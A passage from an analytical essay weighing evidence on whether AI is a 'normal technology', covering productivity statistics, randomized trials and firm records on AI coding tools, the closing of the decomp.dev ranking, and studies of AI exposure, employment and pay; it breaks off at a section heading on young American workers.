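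The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. American executives expect the most, at about 2.3 percent, while German and Australian executives expect 0.9 percent. Sixty percent of firms still expect no gain. These panels have forecast their own sales and hiring well in the past, but only a year ahead and never during the arrival of a new technology. Their expectations are also rising. British executives forecast a gain of 1.5 percent in early 2025 and, less than a year later, a gain of 1.9 percent.

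In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report more positive results from a survey of American executives, who see gains especially in finance and high-skill services. They attribute the gains mostly to new products and higher demand, and much less to cutting costs. But the measured gains are smaller than those the executives perceive. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues present case studies of four industries. They describe quick adoption in computer coding and disappointing results in some other uses. The barriers include regulation, skill shortages and high costs.

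These surveys show that buying AI has not been enough to produce gains, even for most of the firms that say they use it. But they are weak evidence about which view of AI's future is right, because firms that barely use AI should see little effect from it either way.

### The national figures and who gets the credit

American output per hour grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, above the 2.8 percent economists had forecast, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani notes in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1 percent. The table gives longer periods for comparison. The annual figures, which the government revised upward in November, come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, and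 the figure for the computer boom from Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*.

| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s and early 2000s (Delo) | About 3% |
| 2007 to 2019 (The Tribune) | 1.5% |
| Since the end of 2019 (The Tribune) | 2.2% |
| 2024 (Parkiet) | 3.2% |
| 2025 (Parkiet) | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 (The Tribune) | 2.1% |

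Growth has clearly improved since the 2010s, but the timing makes it hard to credit AI. The improvement began before ChatGPT, and growth was faster in 2024 than in 2025 or 2026, although workers used AI more each year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly has earlier causes. They also think large and lasting effects are likely.

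In early 2026, Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He argued in the Financial Times that the American economy was entering a "harvest phase" in which earlier work on AI raises productivity. He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). At about the same time, Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* estimated growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent and listed possible causes other than AI adoption. Spending on data centers raises output whether or not anyone uses AI productively. Stricter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and this raised the average. A sharp fall in temporary employment also raised it.

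The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3 percent, halfway between the two estimates. Brynjolfsson and his critics differed by 0.8 percentage points about a year that had already ended. The AI contribution they were debating is probably smaller than that gap, because the time workers say AI saves them grows by only about half a percentage point of working hours a year. Revisions to the official figures are about as large as the gap. The government first reported growth of 2.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, then lowered it to 1.8 percent. It raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

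Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco try to remove some of the distortions in productivity data by excluding gains that come from working people and machines harder. Their measure rose only 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025, according to Delo. This figure is also an estimate, but it casts doubt on claims that a productivity boom has already begun.

Comparing industries may be more informative than looking at the national total, because a recession or a change in immigration policy affects AI users and non-users roughly alike. *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, by Keynes, describes work at the St. Louis Fed that compared the time workers in each industry said AI saved them with how far the industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT had exceeded its trend from 2015 to 2019. The industries that saved the most time had exceeded their trend by the most.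 Soto and colleagues sort industries by how exposed their work is to AI and find no such change, because the most exposed sectors were already growing faster before ChatGPT. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the result is less clear when the researchers change their assumption about when AI became widespread. Because the results depend on such choices, AI probably does raise productivity, but only slightly or only in a few industries.

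Evidence from other countries is thinner. Keynes also reports strong productivity growth in Britain, but suspects that a higher minimum wage raised average productivity by eliminating some low-paid jobs. Yotzov and colleagues cite a forecast for Europe, based on Acemoglu's method, of a gain of around 1.1 percent over five years. That would be too small to see in a single year's figures.

### The J-curve

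Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" refers to the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and perhaps invent new products, which takes time and money before it brings in any sales. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to reorganize its work around AI for a year. It sells only what the other 90 produce, so measured output per worker falls by about a tenth. The ten have created a better way of working, but national statistics mostly don't count that as output. Later, the whole staff uses the new methods and output per worker jumps. Because most of the investment wasn't counted, some of the jump appears unexplained. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

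The history of electric factories makes this delay plausible, and the delay makes a weak productivity figure compatible with almost any forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that firms have barely started to reorganize, and Brynjolfsson can say that they have been reorganizing and will soon see gains. Someone who thinks AI is overrated can say that no large gains are coming. Someone who expects rapid transformation hardly needs the J-curve, because they expect the large effects to come from later systems.

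If many firms were in the dip of the J-curve, a good number of executives should report that AI had lowered their sales per employee. Few report any effect, and most of those report a gain. They could be wrong, since an executive may not blame AI for a bad year. But most firms still use AI only lightly, and a firm whose staff use a chatbot for a few hours a week has not taken on the expensive reorganization that the J-curve describes. The more likely explanation for weak figures in 2026 is that most of the investment has yet to happen. So far this supports Narayanan and Kapoor on timing, but it also means that the later gains the J-curve predicts could still come.

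If Brynjolfsson turns out to be right that AI's productivity gains began to arrive three years after ChatGPT, they will have come much sooner than electricity's did. That would be a mild problem for "AI as Normal Technology", because such early gains are hard to reconcile with its claim that the large effects take decades.

### How much growth, and for how long

Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how much productivity growth would prove them wrong, so any threshold has to come from history and other people's models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

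| Scenario | Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by 2030 | GDP growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 2.0% |
| Modest change | 4% | 2.4% |
| Substantial change | 12% | 5.4% |
| Extreme change | 30% | 15.4% |

These scenarios are not assigned probabilities, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. Until mid-2026, they differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP. Korinek and colleagues conclude that the small effects in the data so far are consistent with either a modest future or the start of an extreme one. In their model, different kinds of work depend on one another, so making some tasks very cheap has a limited effect while others remain slow. Research also still depends on physical work, so AI's help with new ideas adds less than one percent to productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. They regard this estimate as a lower bound because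 the model leaves out some of the ways AI research could speed itself up.

A fair test would be American output per hour growing by an average of at least 4 percent a year over three consecutive years, ending by 2030. That is about twice the long-run average and one percentage point above the rate during the computer boom. Because total hours worked are hardly rising, it would currently also mean GDP growth of roughly 4 percent or more, which is between the modest and substantial scenarios. Three years is long enough to rule out a fluke like 2024, when growth reached 3.2 percent and then fell back. The test should also require strong output growth in those years, because productivity can jump when a recession eliminates low-paid jobs. The gains should be largest in the industries that use AI most, and they should remain after subtracting data center construction.

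If all that happened, it would count heavily against the normal-technology thesis. Firms would have reorganized on a large scale within eight years of ChatGPT, whereas the comparable surge from electrification in the United States took about four decades to arrive. The outcome would surprise nearly everyone, since even employees of AI companies gave the same median forecast for annual GDP growth as economists, 2.5 percent, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. It is still a good test, because people who take *AI 2027* seriously should give it a much higher probability than Narayanan and Kapoor can.

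Growth of about 3 percent a year through the early 2030s would be harder to interpret. It would match the computer boom in size, so "normal" would be a reasonable word for it. It would suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the size of the effect but expected it too late.

Stagnation would take much longer to count as evidence against either view. If output per hour grew at the 1.5 percent of the 2010s until 2030, both views would still be plausible, for the reasons that Korinek and colleagues give. If it were still growing at that rate in 2035, and firms had had reliable AI agents for several years, that would be strong evidence against the rapid-transformation view. The same growth rate into the mid-2040s would also be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they compare AI to electricity, which eventually led to a surge in factory productivity. Two decades of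 heavy use with no visible gain would suggest that Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent was about right and that AI's economic effect was much smaller than electricity's.

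## Software development, where the barriers are lowest

If AI is going to raise any industry's output quickly, it should do so in software. An AI system can write an entire program without acting in the physical world, and automated tests can check much of the work. Programmers don't need a license, regulators rarely have to approve code before release, and programmers tend to try new tools early. They also leave unusually good records, because the systems they use to share code log nearly every change.

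Evidence from software can support the normal-technology thesis more strongly than it can undermine it. If software firms need decades to benefit much from AI, hospitals and courts are unlikely to be faster, so a long delay would strongly favor Narayanan and Kapoor. Fast change would hurt their case less, since they could reply that most of their speed limits are weak in software, and the question would become whether other fields follow. But they rely on this test themselves. In their June 2026 essay on software engineers, they infer from the absence of mass layoffs that most other professions are even more cushioned.

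### The randomized trials

In the earliest experiment, run in 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave a randomly chosen group GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code as someone typed. Those with Copilot finished about 56 percent faster (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). But examples of simple web servers are probably common in the text that models learn from, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a more complex task in the summer of 2024 and found that AI tools cut the time by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error.

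Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and a large unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own staff between 2022 and 2023. The firms gave Copilot to some developers before others, in a random order. The researchers counted *pull requests*, sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before the changes join the main program. Developers who took up Copilot when their firm offered it completed about 26 percent more pull requests per week, and less experienced developers gained more.

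That figure is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. Only Microsoft's result is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself. Accenture also began another trial, then laid off 42 percent of the participants. That trial's imprecise estimate was negative, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21 percent.

The three firms also show that adoption can be slow even when almost nothing stands in the way. Copilot worked inside the editor that developers already used, yet 30 to 40 percent of them never tried it. But the technology was new, and Microsoft had to end its trial early because the developers without Copilot were asking for it.

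*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain large, public software projects, paid them $150 an hour and had them list real tasks they wanted to do. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

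The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20 percent. Economists had forecast a 39 percent reduction, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average, and the projects were big and old, with more than a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Narayanan and Kapoor list both unreliability and unwritten knowledge as speed limits, so the trial is good evidence that those limits were real in early 2025. Becker and colleagues point out that it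 is weak evidence about people who work on small or unfamiliar projects.

It is also out of date. From August 2025, METR repeated the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save time, though the confidence intervals for both groups include zero. The table's intervals for the three firms are based on the standard errors that Cui and colleagues report.

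| Trial | AI tool | Developers | Effect of AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022–23 (Cui and colleagues) | Copilot suggestions | 1,746 | 27% more pull requests | 2% to 53% more |
| Accenture, 2023 (Cui and colleagues) | Copilot suggestions | 320 | 18% more | 19% fewer to 55% more |
| Electronics manufacturer, 2023 (Cui and colleagues) | Copilot suggestions | 3,054 | 54% more | 30% fewer to 138% more |
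| All three combined (Cui and colleagues) | Copilot suggestions | 4,867 | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |
| February to June 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | Mostly Cursor with Claude | 16 | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
| From August 2025, returning developers (METR) | Agents and other tools | 10 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, new developers (METR) | Agents and other tools | 47 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

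METR does not trust its newer figures because the developers who expected the most from AI stayed out of the trial. The trial required participants to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

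A trial can understate AI's savings if developers keep out the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, cutting the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31 percent. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure only the other seven, where AI cuts 70 hours to 63, and report a saving of 10 percent.

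METR therefore thinks that its estimate is probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding these developers up by early 2026. A speedup is likely, but nobody knows how large it was. Developers who turned down paid work rather than give up AI presumably found it useful, but their refusals don't prove that it saved them much time. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, and some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to prefer it even if it saves no time.

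### A firm that set out to double its output

Since developers now resist working without AI, most of the newer evidence comes from company and market records, which are larger than any trial but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company set no limit on AI use.

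The average active developer completed 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

He and colleagues do not credit AI with the whole increase, because output was rising across the company for other reasons too. They compare each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjust for whatever affected everyone in the same month. This method gives an increase from AI of about 46 percent by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with colleagues who had not started yet, give increases of about 14 and 18 percent, and the larger of these is not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but their evidence still falls well short of showing that AI doubled output.

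Developers could game a target based on counting pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the records suggest that few did. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The share of the company's pull requests that only reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. This is reassuring, but the measure is crude because it misses faults that nobody traces to a particular change.

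The pressure moved to code reviewers, whose number grew by only half while pull requests tripled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a colleague fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with written comments from a colleague fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

This company reorganized how it checks its work within about a year, apparently without breaking its product. That is some evidence against Narayanan's doubt that even software firms have really begun to adapt. But He and colleagues call the site unusually favorable and treat its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

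The company's older code is a better guide to what most firms face. AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories the company had created since 2022, but by about 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's study also worked on large, old projects. Similarly, when factories first adopted electricity, owners of working steam plants gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories.

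For the same reason, demonstrations of agents building software from scratch are weak evidence about established firms. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that small operating systems are common student projects, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods.

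### From code to products that people use

Counts of pull requests can't show whether customers got more or better software. The best evidence on that comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

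The study tracks three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. People who use all three make about 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) than they did before. They work on about 50 percent more projects but publish only about 30 percent more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate these figures. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to a paid GitHub account showed no lasting increase in commits. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging programs, showed an increase of 23 percent, compared with 109 percent for adopters of agents that work alongside the developer.

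The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. It has two parameters. One is the weight on the previous step's output, about 0.75. The other is the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, which they estimate at 0.25. A value that low means the two inputs must go together in nearly fixed proportions, as cars and drivers do. If human effort stays the same, and every quantity is a multiple of its level before AI, the standard formula for such a step is:

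output = (0.75 × input^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Developers with autocomplete wrote 3.28 times as many lines of code. From that figure, the formula predicts 54 percent more files changed, and Demirer and colleagues measured 51 percent. Applying the formula again for commits, pull requests, projects and releases leaves a gain of 9 percent, against a measured 10 percent. The researchers chose the parameters to match these data, so the fit isn't independent evidence, but it shows how tripling the code can raise releases by only about a tenth. If the number of lines were infinite, the formula's first term would vanish and the number of files changed could still grow by only 59 percent.

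This is close to the ceiling in Narayanan's model of office work. But agents that work alongside the developer increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicted, because they also help with later steps. Demirer and colleagues note that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of production as tools improve, so the gap between code and products may narrow.

They also examined four software marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Releases of extensions for Google's Chrome browser roughly doubled, and releases on Google's Play Store recovered a little after years of decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, saw no acceleration. Yet total use of new apps did not rise. On the three largest stores, each month's new arrivals together received about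 as many ratings or downloads in their first three months as before, or fewer. On the App Store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from 79 to 86 percent.

| Measure | What it captures | Finding | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | Coding activity | Up to 180% more | Much of the activity may never reach a user |
| Pull requests (He and colleagues) | Finished changes ready for checking | 109% more per developer, of which AI explains perhaps half | The size and value of a change vary |
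| Reversals (He and colleagues) | Changes that failed badly enough to undo | No rise in their share | Misses faults that developers repair later or never find |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | Versions that users can install | About 30% more | One version can contain any amount of new work |
| Early ratings and downloads (Demirer and colleagues) | Whether people want new apps | No rise | Leaves out software that firms buy or build for themselves |

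The figures for releases and downloads support the normal-technology thesis most, but they probably understate the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month may put three times as much into each one without changing its release count. People also have limited time for phone apps, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. They expect more room for growth in business software, which the marketplace data do not cover. Some evidence also points to a bottleneck inside firms. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes records of 28 million automated jobs at CircleCI, which builds and tests code for software teams. Activity has surged on the side copies where developers try out changes, while the flow of changes into main versions has stayed level or fallen.

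Researchers also disagree about why developers' gains grow over time. He and colleagues find that a developer's output rises with accumulated use of AI, as it would if people had to learn the tools slowly, but they can't separate this effect from that of the better models that arrived during the same months. Demirer and colleagues isolated people who began using Claude Code within three weeks of its release in 2025. These developers' gains held steady through two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then jumped when Opus 4.5 came out in November. People who took up autocomplete in 2022, and whose model did not change for months, showed no growing gain. This cleaner comparison suggests that better models did more than practice. If so, the time people need to learn the tools is a weaker speed limit than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, at least for writing code.

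### Why the engineers are still there

Narayanan and Kapoor's "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't" (11 June 2026) begins with three rounds of layoffs that the press had linked to AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs and its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 after an investor had campaigned for savings. Intuit cut 3,000, and its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor report the same pattern in every such story they examined.

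Their explanation is that writing code was never the main constraint. They cite studies whose estimates of the share of time developers spend writing code range from 9 to 61 percent. After reading many engineers' accounts of their own work, they concluded that the main constraints are deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, because both require a deep understanding of the program and the business that uses it.

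They expect people to keep making the decisions even as AI gets better at making them. Once any company can hand a certain decision to an AI, making it well is no longer an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They also argue that societies can use law and professional norms to keep humans responsible for the results, even if the technical obstacles disappear. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

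Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this supervised work from "vibe coding", in which someone tells an agent what to make and accepts the result without reading the code. In a collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the version the developer saved, and vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human work. The developers had volunteered their sessions, so the figures may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company can't replace its engineers with unqualified people and a chatbot. They also think that people will want much more software as it gets cheaper, so the number of engineers could grow, as it did after earlier improvements in programming.

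Some of the warmest responses to the essay came from people in the industry. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, recommended it, and the essay quotes him as saying that supervising agents exhausts him by 11 in the morning. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) thinks the difference between programming and software engineering shows particularly concretely how human abilities differ from AI's. Both are sympathetic readers. The best objections come from the two large studies of developers.

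One objection is that a person can stay legally responsible for software while doing much less work to check it, just as the head of a factory answers for products that machines inspect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of all pull requests completed the process without review by any human other than the author. The need for someone to be accountable therefore doesn't guarantee as many jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the developers were still supervising their agents, and that reversals can't reveal slow damage to a program that nobody fully understands any more.

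Another objection is that the claim about deciding is hard to refute. If people always move on to harder decisions, evidence that AI now makes some of today's decisions can never count against it. Testing the claim requires measuring how many people a firm needs to make the remaining decisions, because ten engineers who have moved on to harder decisions may do the work that fifty did before.

Narayanan and Kapoor make one claim that is easy to test, that AI has already compressed most of the execution, so making it instant and perfect would be only a small change. Demirer and colleagues' results point the other way. Each generation of tools increased releases as well as code, with releases rising about 10 percent with autocomplete and about 20 percent more with agents. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an eightfold rise in lines of code beside a 30 percent rise in releases, but the first figure covers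 one generation of agents and the second covers agents and autocomplete together. The contrast is real, but it obscures the rise in releases with each generation of tools.

Software is also a less reliable guide to other professions than it seems. It has few legal barriers, but one wrong line can stop a whole program, and new code has to fit with millions of existing lines. A translator's page or an illustrator's drawing is more or less self-contained. Some work that requires no license and doesn't have to fit into a large system may therefore change faster than software has.

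The employment evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They cite research by Federal Reserve economists, who find that the number of American coders is still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. That average can hide worse outcomes for particular groups, such as young developers.

### What happened to decomp.dev

AI transformed decompilation, a niche area of programming, within months. Decompilation means reconstructing the unpublished source code of a finished program, such as an old video game. In the strictest form, hobbyists write code that compiles into exactly the same machine instructions as the original. They do this to understand how a game works, preserve it, or adapt it to new computers, and a single game could take volunteers years. Since 2024, Luke Street, a programmer known online as encounter, had run decomp.dev,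 a site that tracked and ranked many such projects by their progress.

In October 2026, Street announced that he was closing the public index and the ranking. By his account in Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, AI had been of mixed use for years and then improved quickly. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 seemed to know the hobbyists' own tools without explanation, but their work was expensive and needed a lot of cleanup. Later models, especially GPT-6 Astra, were faster and cheaper and could stay on a task for longer. Volunteers had been working on the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* since July 2020. According to a community member in PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали*, Astra completed the last sections, solving in about a day problems that had taken specialists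 months.

Street said that AI, with guidance and human review, could speed up decompilation significantly. He objected to strangers copying unfinished projects, completing them with AI against the wishes of the people who had started them, and racing to publish rough versions of the games. GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports that he thought the progress bar, which had once motivated people, had become a "hollow numbers game". Gameliner's *Decompilatie website stopt* adds that the site would stay online for existing projects but refuse new ones.

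Nobody lost a salary, and decompilation is very different from ordinary software engineering. The original game determines what to build, a computer can confirm that the result is exactly right, there are no customers, and no one is liable for mistakes. So the episode fits the claim that AI moves quickly where those barriers are missing. It still counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to improve largely through use in each field. Street believes that companies trained their models specifically on matching decompilation, which would mean that the skill came with a new release rather than from years of feedback from the hobbyists.

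The speed also casts doubt on any general expectation that people will have time to adjust. Less than a year passed between the first models that could do the task, though clumsily, and the closing of the ranking. Other work that can be checked exactly and automatically, such as translating a program from an old programming language into a new one, could change just as abruptly.

### The test for software firms

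A higher share of AI-written code is not evidence for or against the thesis, because both camps expect it. Narayanan and Kapoor would be in serious trouble if growth in releases caught up with growth in code. Suppose that by the end of 2029 developers were publishing at least twice as many releases as before they had AI, that people were using the additional software, and that the gain held for established products with old code and for software that businesses buy. Under Narayanan's model of office work, output could not double if AI sped up only execution. A doubling would therefore mean that AI had also taken over much of the deciding and checking, within about five years of the first widely used coding agents.

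The evidence would be even stronger if ordinary software firms were selling successful products that no employee had specified in any detail or checked before release. Such firms are plausible by 2029 on the rapid-transformation view but should be very rare on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Fast change in software alone would not refute the thesis for medicine or law, but it would remove the argument that those fields must change slowly because even software does. Slow change would take longer to establish. If coding agents became good enough for firms to reorganize around them with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the five-year test falls in late 2030. If firms still have about the same number of engineers per product by then, and release only a little more than they did in 2024, that would be strong evidence that something other than the models' abilities is limiting change.

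## Jobs, hiring and pay

The claim about how many engineers a software firm needs is one case of a wider claim about work. In the slides for his World Bank talk, Narayanan describes jobs as bundles of tasks and says that AI automates tasks, not jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates this with Karen Levy's research on truck drivers. Besides driving, they inspect the truck twice a day, keep food at the right temperature, make repairs, deal with paperwork and sometimes wait hours for a loading bay. Software that can drive on a highway doesn't do these other tasks.

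Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar changes across the economy over decades. They expect each job to lose some tasks and gain others, mostly telling AI what to do and checking the results, while most people stay employed. The argument that people want more software as it gets cheaper also applies to other work, according to Narayanan's July 2026 keynote in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Cash machines made it affordable for banks to open many more branches, so the number of tellers grew. AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which gives lawyers more to do.

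That argument depends on demand. If a bank can run a branch with half the tellers, it needs twice as many branches to keep all its tellers, and customers may not want that many.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their own expectations about labor aggressive by economists' standards, but these look mild beside a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites his forecast as the opposite extreme from Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, omits the word "entry-level" when it reports the forecast, which makes the claim far bigger. Narayanan told Mounk that he strongly opposes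 planning for mass joblessness because he thinks ordinary policies such as retraining will have time to work.

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil traces the disagreement to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. Mass unemployment requires both reliable AI soon and weak job creation. Low unemployment is therefore poor evidence that AI is advancing slowly, because AI could be advancing fast while people find new work quickly.

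### How researchers score exposure

Most studies of AI and jobs lack data on who uses AI, so they compare occupations by their *exposure* to it. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, summarizes the method as asking which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. Researchers usually take the tasks from the Labor Department's database and judge whether a chatbot could save significant time on each one. If it could do so for seven of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, the job scores 70 percent. They then rank the occupations by score and often divide them into five groups, called quintiles. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders rank near the top.

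People in jobs with high exposure scores don't necessarily use AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* compares exposure scores with records of what people do with Claude and finds little correlation. The scores also don't show whether AI will replace these workers or make them more valuable. A study that finds exposed jobs doing badly may therefore be measuring the effect of something else that has hurt those jobs since 2022.

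An October 2025 report from the Budget Lab at Yale University, summarized in the Brookings article, tracked the share of Americans in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. An assessment in June 2026 again found no clear relationship between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

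The Yale researchers conclude that AI's path resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis more than *AI 2027*. This conclusion overstates the evidence, because *AI 2027* also predicts that the largest effects will come later. The researchers concede that their method would detect only large disruptions.

SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were already putting many people out of work, the rate should have risen clearly more among the most exposed workers.

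### Danish workers and their pay

Researchers in Denmark don't have to rely on exposure scores, because the country's statistics office can survey workers and match their answers to official records. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, all in eleven highly exposed occupations such as accounting, law, teaching and customer support. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared.

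Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose chatbot users earned 10 percent more than their colleagues before ChatGPT and still earn 10 percent more now. The estimated effect is then zero, because whatever made the users better paid was there before ChatGPT.

The study found that chatbots had almost exactly zero average effect on earnings, hours and wages, with enough precision to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result holds for people who use chatbots every day and for people whose employers encourage and train them to do so. Among chatbot users, 97.7 percent said the tools had not affected their earnings.

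Chatbots did change how some people worked. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and offered training, 28 percent of workers used them daily and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Across all workplaces, 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Where employers had an active AI policy, 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this kind of change, but few workers had experienced it by 2024.

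Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did had pay growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish workers. Those who switched were too few to affect the average, and people who change occupation may often do so for better pay, with or without a chatbot.

The study ends before capable coding agents spread. Its comparison of employers also understates the contrast between using AI and not using it, because about 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work even where their employer did nothing to support it.

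### Young workers in America

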